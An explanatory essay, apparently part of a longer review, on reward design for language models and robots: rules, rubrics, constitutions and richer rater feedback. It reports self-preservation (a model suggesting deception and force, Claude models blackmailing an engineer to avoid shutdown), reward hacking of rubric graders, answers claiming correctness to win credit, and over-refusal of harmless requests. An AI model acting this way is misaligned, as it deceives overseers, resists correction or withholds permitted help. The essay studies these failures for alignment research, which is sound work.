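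But a rule covers only what its author thought of, so a developer who relies on rules alone loses what people can notice when they judge the whole reply. They can react to a fault that nobody has listed, as OpenAI's testers did when the April model felt slightly off to them. People can also see that a reply is bad even though it satisfies every rule, or that an unusual case calls for breaking one.

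### Twenty-three rules for a chatbot

Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, used both kinds of feedback to train Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that searched the web to answer factual questions. In one task, raters picked the best of several replies. In the other, they received a single rule, such as "Do not offer financial advice", tried to get the chatbot to break it, and recorded whether they had succeeded.

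A separate reward model was trained on each kind of label. The rule model took a conversation and the text of a rule as input, and estimated the probability that the chatbot had broken that rule. During reinforcement learning, the reward was the preference score plus the average of the rule scores, after rescaling.

When people tried to make the finished system break the targeted rule, it did so in 8% of conversations. In a separate run, training on preferences alone made the replies much more popular but increased rule-breaking. Many of the raters who compared replies had never done the rule task, so they may have chosen rule-breaking replies without knowing it. The rules therefore conveyed something missing from the overall preferences.

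Training helped Sparrow follow some rules, but not those about stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, and medical and legal advice. The researchers had collected less data on these, partly to spare raters upsetting material, and Sparrow often found web pages that seemed to support a medical answer.

Glaese and colleagues also tested whether one broad rule could replace the specific ones. In 538 conversations, raters tried to get the chatbot to break a specific rule, and in another 540 they tried to get it to do anything harmful. The instructions for the second set of conversations listed all the specific harms, but raters still seldom asked for financial advice. Other people who later judged the conversations agreed more about whether the chatbot had broken any specific rule (0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) than about whether it had been harmful in general (0.37).

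The specific labels were also easier to learn from. Given one conversation that broke a rule and one that didn't, a reward model trained on rule-by-rule labels identified the one that broke the rule 85% of the time, compared with 77% for a model trained only on "safe" or "unsafe" labels. With half the data, the rule-by-rule model still reached 81%. This comparison favours the rules somewhat, because the test counted only breaches of listed rules, so detecting other problems could not raise the general model's score.

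At least 19 of the 566 conversations that probed for general harm (about 3%) revealed harms that no specific rule covered, all involving dangerous information or misinformation. A broad question can therefore help developers identify rules to add, even though it is a poor training signal by these measures.

Some harms don't appear in any single conversation. A chatbot could obey the rule against stereotypes in every conversation and still hardly ever mention women when people ask about notable scientists. On one set of ambiguous questions about social groups, reinforcement learning raised Sparrow's bias score from 0.05 to 0.10, where 0 is an even balance and 1 means always giving the stereotyped answer. Raters judging one conversation could not have detected this increase, whether they checked for rule violations or gave an overall rating.

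### Splitting a refusal into propositions

Two years later, OpenAI used a similar approach with a language model doing the checking. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) wanted a chatbot that would refuse dangerous requests briefly and politely but still help with harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process.

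Mu and colleagues split the desired behaviour into propositions, which are statements about a reply that are either true or false. A good refusal, for example, contains a short apology and says clearly that the chatbot can't help. It doesn't criticise the user, go off topic or supply part of what the user asked for. They had observed that language models answer narrow questions like these more accurately than they rate a reply against a whole policy. Accuracy still depended heavily on the size of the grading model. The largest model matched the researchers' own labels 94% of the time, and the smallest 44%.

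The grader's answers enter the reward directly:

R_tot(p, c) = R_rm(p, c) + Σ wᵢ·φᵢ(p, c)

Here p is the prompt and c the reply. R_rm is the score from an ordinary reward model, which in the main experiment had learned only from ratings of helpfulness. Each φᵢ is a number from the grader, typically the probability that a proposition is true, and wᵢ is its weight. To set the weights, the researchers generated replies of known quality and penalised any pair in which the better reply didn't lead by at least one point:

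penalty = max(0, 1 + R_tot(worse) − R_tot(better))

In the invented example below, someone has asked for dangerous instructions, and the grader is certain about every proposition. The weights are in brackets.

| Reply | Helpfulness score | Refuses (+1) | Criticises the user (−1.5) | Complies (−3) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, polite refusal | 0.5 | yes | no | no | 1.5 |
| Refusal with a lecture | 0.7 | yes | yes | no | 0.2 |
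| The instructions | 2.0 | no | no | yes | −1.0 |

The helpfulness score alone would rank the instructions first. With the rules added, the replies are in the right order and their scores differ by more than a point, so the penalty is zero.

For comparison, OpenAI trained another model with human safety ratings. Experienced annotators followed detailed guidelines to score four replies to each prompt on a scale of 1 to 7. Researchers then judged the resulting chatbots without knowing which was which.

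| Training | Replies without disallowed content | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% |
| With rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The paper combines the two columns into one figure, 97.1 for the rule-trained model and 91.7 for the model trained on human ratings, but this figure counts a needless refusal as being as bad as an unsafe reply. The model trained on human ratings was safer. On unsafe prompts from real chat logs, an automated check found disallowed content in 0.2% of its replies and 4% of the rule-trained model's. How often it refused harmless requests also depended on the prompts. On a public set of harmless requests that sound alarming, it refused 4.5%, while the rule-trained model refused 0.5%.

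The first model trained on the human ratings refused every harmless request in the evaluation. The annotators knew that refusing a harmless request was bad, but their ratings could show this only when one of the four replies was a refusal, and that was true of only a third of the harmless prompts. The dangerous prompts produced many good refusals, which received high scores. The reward model's training data therefore contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones, and the model gave needless refusals almost the same score as helpful answers. Safety ratings made up only 1% of that data.

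Every label in that dataset could have been correct. The researchers fixed the problem by adding refusals of harmless prompts to the data, and the 84.7% in the table comes from the model trained after this change. Rules don't need a balanced dataset in the same way, because the grader penalises a needless refusal whenever the chatbot produces one during training.

A second failure occurred because some annotators had apparently not considered where the user might be. When ranking replies to people who had mentioned self-harm, they favoured those that gave an American suicide hotline number, which is no help to someone in another country. The same annotators would have repeated the mistake in further ratings, and a rule could correct it only after somebody had noticed it.

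Mu and colleagues expect rules to be harder to write for subjective tasks such as producing a good essay. They suggest using rules for what is easy to specify, such as avoiding slang, and human ratings for qualities such as coherence.

### A marking scheme for every question

More recent work writes the rules separately for each prompt. Such a list is called a rubric, like the marking scheme for an exam question. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write rubrics of 7 to 20 criteria for about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, usually with a reference answer to work from. In the simplest version, the reward is the share of the available weight that an answer earns:

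reward = Σ wⱼ·cⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't.

One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man whose blood is dangerously acidic. A standard formula gives 780 units, but correcting the acidity all at once is risky, so the reference answer recommends about 150 over the first four hours. The table shows how two invented answers score under the paper's rubric and training weights. One just gives the right dose, while the other applies the formula to the patient's figures and recommends all 780 units immediately.

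| Criterion | Weight | Short, correct answer | Dangerous answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | no | yes |
| Recommends about 150 units over four hours | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Explains why the correction is only partial | 0.7 | no | no |
| Shows the calculation, then the reduced dose | 0.7 | no | no |
| Uses the patient's data accurately | 0.7 | no | yes |
| Interprets the acidity as needing caution | 0.3 | no | no |
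| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast | 0.9 | no | no |
| Score | | 19% | 32% |

The dangerous answer scores higher because it can earn the remaining marks even with the wrong dose. A doctor comparing the two would surely choose the other. Gunjal and colleagues got their best overall results when the judge read the rubric but then gave a single score for the whole answer. They say fixed sums offer more control but may be brittle.

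Rubrics improved on unaided scores. The table shows results on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, for models trained with each kind of reward.

| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| One score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| One score, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |
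| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Training with rubrics improved on training with a single score by up to 31% in relative terms on the full HealthBench and 7% on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. A reference answer helped about as much as a rubric, and having both helped most. HealthBench also grades answers against rubrics, so it favors models trained with them, and GPT-4o-mini judged answers in both training and testing. The smaller gain on GPQA is stronger evidence because each question there has one right answer.

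Gunjal and colleagues included "pitfall" criteria, which describe mistakes to avoid, but removing them left the score unchanged at 37.2%. They suggest that good pitfalls are hard to generate because doing so requires predicting how the model will go wrong. That is the usual objection to rules, and it mattered more as training went on.

### Better coverage and worse answers

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a model can earn marks it doesn't deserve: the grader can misapply the rubric, or the rubric can leave something out.

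To measure grading errors, the researchers took the criteria that the training grader newly credited an answer with meeting, and calculated the share of those credits that three stronger models all rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. A common error was to give credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion. In the bicarbonate example, the dangerous answer's score would rise from 32% to 45% if the grader credited its calculation and overlooked the missing reduced dose. With a stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, the share of wrong credits stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

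On HealthBench, the medical model trained with the weak grader reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Training on the rubrics did improve the model, but the reward kept rising after the answers began to get worse.

Training with a stronger grader did not remove the gap between rubric-based and overall judgments. Mahmoud and colleagues had three strong models judge pairs of medical answers, one from before this training and one from after. With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the original model's answer on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

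The rubrics help explain this. About 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to checking that its claims were true or that it avoided something. Listing the facts a good answer mentions is much easier than listing all the ways an answer could mislead. During training, the answers became longer and made more claims, including more false ones. The evidence for this explanation is only correlational, since nobody retrained the model on rebalanced rubrics. The study also ran each configuration only once. Its verdicts without a rubric came from language models, so it can't show how often doctors would have agreed with them.

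*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that rubric training raised a measure of coverage by 5 points and lowered appropriateness by 28, to less than half its starting level. This pattern held at two model sizes and in every repeated run. When judges from two model families compared answers without a rubric, one family preferred the model without rubric training in about two thirds of pairs, and the other did in nearly all pairs.

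Models can also learn to address the grader. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes answers that earned credit for claiming to be correct. When the researchers told the grader to ignore such claims and to quote supporting text for each criterion about content, the scores fell. At one point in training, all eight sampled answers received full marks on 41% of prompts, where the rubric scores therefore no longer distinguished better answers from worse ones.

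Researchers have proposed several fixes. *RubricArmor* (2026) checks a rubric for defects before training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) omits randomly chosen criteria at each training step, which makes it harder for a model to exploit the wording of any one criterion. But dropping criteria can't add one that nobody wrote, and an overall comparison without the rubric originally revealed the problem.

### Principles in place of lists

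If no list of rules can be complete, a developer could instead state the purpose behind the rules and let the model work out the cases. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested this at Anthropic in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*. In Constitutional AI, a language model uses a written principle to pick the better of two replies, and its choices replace human labels in training a preference model.

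Training on human feedback left some subtle problems. When one model trained this way to be helpful was asked what it would do if others might take away something essential to its survival, its suggestions included secrecy, force and deception. The researchers wrote one set of principles against five specific traits, such as a stated desire for power or self-preservation. They based a second set only on what was best for humanity. For example, one principle was to choose the reply that someone who deeply loves humanity would prefer. They then trained preference models on the same questions and pairs of replies, changing only the principles.

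The specific principles were somewhat better at penalising the traits they named. The general ones came close on several tests, but their accuracy at identifying the harmless answer was only about 60% when the trait was insisting on an identity of its own, compared with 50% for guessing. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is less obviously connected to the good of humanity. The general principles did better than the specific ones on ordinary harmful replies, which neither set described, and even outperformed a preference model trained on human ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness. But they seemed to work against the subtler traits only in the largest model, which had 175 billion parameters.

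A general principle covers more because the model supplies the details, but this is also a weakness. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the model fills in a phrase like "good for humanity" from its training data, and may adopt whichever perspectives are most common there. People who read the principle can't see how the model interprets it. Kundu and colleagues acknowledge this drawback. Their tests also measured only what models stated and preferred in text, not what they would do if they could act.

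### Do reasons carry over to new cases?

Anthropic currently tries to narrow that gap by explaining its reasons at length. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that the company wants from its model Claude. The document has about 20,000 words and is used in both supervised and reinforcement learning, according to Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) in *Scaling Laws*. Anthropic announced in January 2026 that the document replaced a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, while keeping firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. In W Magazine's *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?*, Askell says the aim is to enable Claude to "use good judgment in difficult cases".

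*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether explanations help. Earlier Claude models had sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers tested ways of preventing this in Claude Sonnet 4, using three scenarios in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

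| Further training | Amount of text (tokens) | Bad choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Right actions in similar dilemmas | about 30 million | 15% |
| Right actions, with more reasoning about values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

In the second and third rows, Claude did the right thing in every example. To get the extra reasoning, the researchers added instructions when generating the replies, such as to consider its values and be open about its uncertainty, and removed them before training. They also tried selecting examples with the preference model used in RLHF, which worked even less well than selecting for the right action. They think that model was poor at judging how an AI should behave in such situations.

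The last row is more surprising, because those examples never put the AI itself in a dilemma. A user asks for advice, for example about getting around oversight to reach a reasonable goal, and Claude explains what it would recommend and why. A final step rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without this step, the rate of bad choices was 19%, so practice at giving advice was not enough.

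These comparisons don't isolate the effect of reasons, because the added instructions also told Claude to defer to people and respect established rules, and the rewriting changed what the answers recommended as well as how they justified it. Richer examples that were closer to the constitution did much better than examples that showed only the correct action, but it is less certain how much of that improvement came from the explanations.

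Training on close copies of a test can also hide a problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on dilemmas like those in the tests, almost never chose blackmail. But in situations very different from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model trained with the newer methods. Similarly, the experimental model trained on 3 million tokens of advice did better on a broader audit than the models trained on many more tokens of test-like dilemmas.

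In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories of AIs behaving well, some of which described the characters' reasons. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers say they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in scenarios their tests don't cover.

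Other results are less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports training a model on documents about either well-behaved or badly behaved AIs. The documents about badly behaved AIs made the model behave worse in settings similar to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. In more realistic tests of chat and autonomous work, the choice of documents made little difference. OpenAI used different documents and a different model, so this doesn't contradict Anthropic's finding, but it suggests that the benefit depends on details nobody yet understands well.

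Kutasov and colleagues can't fully explain why some of the training carried over surprisingly far, and they warn that the methods may become less effective as models become more capable. A fairer test of the effect of giving reasons would be to train two models on examples with the same actions and values, and with explanations of equal length that make sense in only one set. Researchers could then compare the models in situations that neither the examples nor the constitution describes.

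## Asking raters for parts, reasons and free text

Raters could supply some of the considerations that written rules miss if the feedback format let them give more than a choice or an overall score.

Dawes describes a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn in which doctors' overall ratings lost nearly all the useful information in their observations. Expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. They coded features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. All the patients died, so Einhorn could compare the ratings with how long each one had lived. The correlations were close to zero, and some had the wrong sign. But a regression on the coded features did predict survival.

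The regression had an advantage, because Einhorn fitted its weights to the survival times, while the doctors had rated severity. Still, the doctors had evidently seen and recorded relevant information that their overall ratings did not convey. A linear model of those ratings might not have recovered it either, because the consistency that helped Goldberg's models would not help if the doctors had weighted the features wrongly.

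Chatbot developers rarely have an outcome like survival time to fit weights to. *In defense of clinical judgment … and mechanical prediction* (Dana and Thomas, 2006) offers some encouragement. In one study, prediction models built only from clinicians' speculations performed well against statistical regressions. In another, people's overall predictions were less accurate than a mechanical combination of their smaller judgments. Yu and Kuncel's hiring data, in which summed ratings beat overall ones, fit this pattern.

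Asking raters to judge each part separately doesn't help when they get the parts wrong. *Toward Normative Systems MIM*, which describes a program for diagnosing lymph-node disease, says that pathologists may misread features under the microscope or combine the evidence badly. Recording each feature separately helps only with the second problem.

### Ties and degrees of preference

The smallest change to an A-or-B format is to let raters declare a tie or say how much better one answer is. Developers often collect these answers and then throw them away. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta's Llama 3 team had annotators choose between four degrees of preference, then treated the top two as identical and discarded the rest.

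Liu and colleagues keep them by replacing the usual label of 1 or 0 with a number Z between 0 and 1:

loss = −Z·ln σ(d) − (1 − Z)·ln σ(−d)

Here d is the gap r(A) − r(B), and σ turns it into a Bradley–Terry probability. Z is 0.5 for a tie and might be 0.75 for "slightly better". The loss is lowest when σ(d) equals the average Z, so if raters always call A slightly better than B, the gap ends up at ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

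To justify scoring "slightly better" as 0.75, Liu and colleagues suggest telling raters that it means 75% of people would prefer that answer. Their theory requires the labels for each pair to average out to the true share of people who prefer A. Suppose that share is 80%. Plain labels, which don't allow ties, then favour A 80% of the time. If ties are allowed and count as 0.5, 60% votes for A and 40% ties give the same average, but the variance is 0.06 instead of 0.16. About 38 such labels therefore estimate the share as precisely as 100 plain ones.

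That is a saving, but it doesn't add a new consideration. Liu and colleagues prove that, under their assumption, both formats have the same expected loss, so with unlimited data they would lead to the same reward model. In the student-aid example, a low-income student who followed the guideline would report that only 20% of users want the grant information, not how much it matters to them. Raters who ignore the guideline and call a corrected spelling mistake "slightly better", even though everyone would prefer the correction, break the assumption but do convey something about the size of the improvement.

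In their experiments, reward models trained on finer scales were more accurate on both familiar and new kinds of data. Including some tied pairs also helped, with the total number of training pairs held fixed. Neither result measures the gain for equal effort, because estimating what 75% of people would think may take longer than picking an answer. The extra time could be small, as it was when Whitfill and Slocum asked raters to put a price on their preferences.

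### Naming the features that mattered

A rating of how strongly someone prefers an option still doesn't include the reason. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose between two mushrooms, say which was better on individual features such as colour or smell, and describe the features that mattered to their choice.

These answers enter training in two ways. The feature-by-feature choices get a Bradley–Terry loss of their own, which the method adds to the ordinary one:

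loss = (1 − β)·(loss on whole mushrooms) + β·(loss on single features)

The method uses people's descriptions to make new comparisons, assuming that a feature the person didn't mention didn't matter. If someone prefers a large red box to a small blue one because of its size, the method adds a pair in which a large blue box is preferred to a small red one. This breaks the correlation between size and color, the kind of correlation that led Hwang and colleagues' reward model to learn redness. When two mushrooms differ on six features and the person mentions one, swapping the other five in every combination turns one answer into 2⁵ = 32 comparisons.

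The method needed fewer pairs to learn an accurate reward than learning from choices alone did, especially when only one of the six features mattered. This held in simulation and with 36 participants, 12 for each type of question.

It is less clear how much effort the extra answers take. Participants who answered all the questions did not take significantly longer than those who only chose between mushrooms. But participants who compared individual features without writing descriptions did take longer, although they had less to do than those who answered everything. The groups were probably too small to measure effort reliably. The accuracy results are also based on the number of mushroom pairs compared rather than the time spent.

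Swapping features, which is easy with mushrooms, is hard with text; Peng and colleagues note that nobody can simply swap the toxicity of two replies. Some preferences also don't divide into features. For example, a person may prefer a football to a basketball without caring about bounce, colour or size.

Hwang and colleagues found a way to use reasons without editing the outputs. A language model converts the reason, such as "the cube is larger", into a direction in the space where the reward model represents each clip. The clip's reward then splits into a part along that direction, r∥, and a remainder, r⊥. The main terms of the loss are

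Bradley–Terry loss on r∥ + λ·(r⊥(A) − r⊥(B))²

The stated reason has to account for the choice, and λ sets the penalty for any other difference between the clips. The table shows how often reward models using camera images predicted the right choice in the cube-picking task after the colours were swapped. All the models trained on several tasks at once, with the larger cube red in some and blue in others.

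| Training | Two tasks | Four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 17% | 53% |
| Choices, with the reason as an extra score to learn | 29% | 81% |
| Choices, with the reward split by the reason | 71% | 96% |

The same sentence helped far more when the training used it to rule out other explanations. More comparisons would not have been a good substitute. When Hwang and colleagues varied the number from 200 to 2,000 per task, in a version that used object positions instead of images, the models without the split soon stopped improving much. Reasons may not be needed for every pair, though. Accuracy on the swapped colours was 78% with reasons for only a quarter of the pairs and 82% with reasons for all of them.

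Software generated all of these reasons, and in the cube tasks the reason was always correct and the same. In another set of simulated tasks, with misleading background colours, a looser version of the method worked better when the reasons varied. This version allows other differences between the clips as long as the stated reason outweighs them, which is closer to how people choose.

### Dimensions in the rater's own words

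In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), raters name the features themselves instead of working from a fixed list, as with the mushrooms. A rater watches two videos of a robot, names a feature such as speed or carefulness, and says which attempt was better on it, repeating this for as many features as they like. Naming a feature takes only a phrase, whereas the feature traces described earlier required moving the robot's arm by hand.

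One reward model covers all the dimensions, taking the video and the rater's phrase as input. Its training loss is the sum of the Bradley–Terry losses for every dimension the rater used. Because the model builds on one already trained on language, what it learns about "speed" can also apply to "fast" and "efficient". The researchers then train the robot on past attempts labelled with their scores on a representative set of dimensions, and set high scores as its target when it runs.

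The format let raters express considerations that an overall choice would have obscured. When the robot served toast, one attempt might use the gripper's fingers, which is unhygienic, while another might use the spatula but drop the toast. Across 295 pairs of attempts at this task, raters made 1,477 comparisons under 41 different labels. Their concerns also changed as the robot improved. While it was learning to fold shorts, a rater first noted whether each fold happened, and later noted wrinkles and alignment.

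On four tasks with a real robot arm, the method beat the next best by 38 percentage points on average. The closest comparison with ordinary choices comes from two simulated tasks, where the researchers matched either the number of pairs or the number of comparisons:

| Training signal | Rearranging objects (success rate) | Placing a nut on the right-hand peg (throughput) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall choices, same number of pairs | 0.73 | 0.67 |
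| Overall choices, same number of comparisons | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Named dimensions | 0.84 | 1.19 |
| Named dimensions, scores averaged | 0.18 | 0.83 |

With equal numbers of comparisons, the advantage in rearranging objects is only 0.05. That is smaller than the method's standard error of 0.09 over three runs, so it could be luck. The advantage with the nut is much clearer. The training data contained fast placements on the left peg and slow ones on the right, and only the robot trained on separate dimensions learned to place the nut quickly on the right peg.

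The last row of the table recalls Einhorn's doctors. The method there uses the same kind of reward model as the row above, but averages the scores into a single number before training the robot. The training algorithm was different too, so averaging may not explain the whole drop. But the result suggests that collecting separate judgments is of limited use if the system immediately merges them.

An equal number of comparisons doesn't mean equal effort either. Torne and colleagues found that a label on a named dimension took about half as long as an overall choice, because the rater had already watched the videos. In the toast task, raters gave about five labels per pair, so each pair would have taken about two and a half times as long as a single overall choice. If those figures also held for the simulated tasks, raters making overall choices could have covered two and a half times as many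 pairs in the same time. With that many choices, the success rate at rearranging objects would probably have been between 0.73 and 0.79.

The labels show which attempt was faster and which was cleaner, but not how much faster an attempt must be to make up for a dropped slice of toast. Whoever sets the robot's target scores has to decide that.

### What comments add to a choice

A review of this field, *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), argues that binary choices are enough to recover the general direction of people's preferences. More specific aims, such as finding where a chain of reasoning goes wrong, need richer feedback.

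The evidence for the first half is weaker than it looks. The review analyses HelpSteer3, a dataset in which several annotators compared each pair of answers, scored the difference and wrote comments. It measures how well one annotator's feedback predicts the majority's choice, and finds that the score and comments added little to the annotator's own choice. But because the target was a binary choice, a comment about an invented citation could count only if it helped predict which answer won, so the test could not have detected most of what makes comments valuable.

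In another, more informative test in the review, comments carried about 0.89 bits of information about how strongly the annotator preferred an answer, beyond the choice itself. When the researchers shuffled the comments between annotators, the figure fell to about zero. Some of this information may just repeat the score, since a person who has just given one can easily put it into words. According to the review, comments also explain why annotators disagree, but in the appendix the researchers predict disagreement from the answers alone.

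The review supports the second half of its claim with earlier work. It cites a 2023 paper by Scheurer and colleagues as evidence that language can be more efficient than numerical rewards, and papers by Uesato, Lightman and their colleagues as evidence that feedback on intermediate steps improves reasoning. The work on intermediate steps supports giving feedback on each step, but it doesn't show that the feedback has to be in language. If a ten-step solution contains one mistake, the label "wrong" doesn't show which step is at fault, but a tick or cross beside each step would, without any explanation. Raters need language when the feedback form has no option for the kind of fault they have found.

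A comment must be converted into a training signal before a system can learn from it. One approach has a language model rewrite the answer to follow the comment, then trains the system to imitate the rewritten answer. Another trains a reward model to write a critique before it gives a score. Both depend on a model understanding what the person meant, which the review calls an open challenge. The review also finds that developers often reduce detailed comments to a score or a choice, which loses much of what raters asked for.

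Peng and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when they tested their method on flight bookings. One customer had written that more stops were good but long stops were bad. GPT-4 converted each description into eight yes-or-no answers about which features mattered. The answers showed that the number of stops mattered but not that the customer wanted more of them, so the learner had to infer this from the customer's choices. Even so, the method learned more accurate rewards from fewer comparisons than a method that used only choices.

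### Reasons people give and reasons they have

All these methods work better if people know why they prefer something, and most of the experiments made sure that they did. Peng and colleagues gave participants a formula for tastiness and taught them to calculate it. Hwang and colleagues' software produced its reasons from the task itself. Torne and colleagues let raters choose their own dimensions, but they measured how well the robots performed, not whether those dimensions had driven the raters' preferences.

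Real explanations are less dependable. Many of the written explanations that Movva and colleagues checked matched none of the features their method found in the pair. Raters may often have given the wrong reason, though a mismatch doesn't prove this, because the method could have missed the true one.

Some of that error would remain even with a more detailed form. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers marked factual errors separately from other faults and still missed many of them in assertive answers. A rater swayed by a confident tone will probably say they chose the answer for its accuracy. The reward model is then trained on a false reason, and a method that treats everything else as irrelevant will rely on that reason.

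A rater who leaves out a reason can also introduce errors. Suppose someone picks a mushroom for its colour and smell but mentions only the colour. Peng and colleagues' method would treat smell as irrelevant and swap it in 16 of the 32 comparisons it makes from that answer. Some of those 16 could have the wrong label. A choice with no stated reason would not have implied that smell was irrelevant.

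People may also be unable to explain their judgments. The testers who thought OpenAI's April model felt slightly off could not say why. A form that required an explanation would have pushed them to guess or drop the objection.

### Training raters to fit the formula

A developer can change how people use the existing answers instead of adding new ones to the format. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested ways to make people's choices more closely match the formula used to learn from them.

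The formula depends on an assumption about what people are comparing. The usual assumption is that people watching two clips of a delivery vehicle moving around a grid compare the total reward each vehicle collects. But they might instead compare how good the decisions were. A lottery winner gets a high reward, but buying the ticket was still a bad decision. If people judge decisions, a formula based on total reward will give the wrong interpretation of their choices.

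The researchers taught everyone the same scoring rules and then tried to steer them towards one way of judging or the other:

- Showing people the relevant totals beside each clip brought their choices significantly closer to the intended formula, whichever it was. This isn't practical outside an experiment, because calculating the totals requires the reward that the system is supposed to learn.
- Training people to judge in a particular way also worked. When they moved on to a new game, the training still had an effect for total reward but not for the quality of decisions, perhaps because calculating the latter had tired them out.
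- Rewording the question had smaller effects. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved people significantly towards total reward, but "Which path reflects better decision-making?" did not produce a significant shift.

The tests of training and wording had only nine or ten people in each group. In a version of the game with random outcomes, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people think about expected results, but the question significantly shifted their choices towards judging decisions.

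In most of the experiments, the new choices also led to better learned rewards. In one exception, people trained to judge by total reward followed that formula more closely than untrained people did, but the rewards learned from their choices were worse. The researchers attribute this to a weakness of the formula, since choices that follow it may not be enough to identify the right reward.

Wording and rater training could help when raters are answering different questions, as in HH-RLHF. But people also adjust their answers deliberately. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which annotators who believed they were training a system sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach it the norms they wanted it to have.

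In the delivery game, any departure from the scoring rules was a mistake, because the researchers had written the rules. With a chatbot, a rater may depart from the expected pattern because they noticed a harm that nobody listed. Training that rater to answer more predictably could make the labels easier to fit while removing the only sign of the harm.
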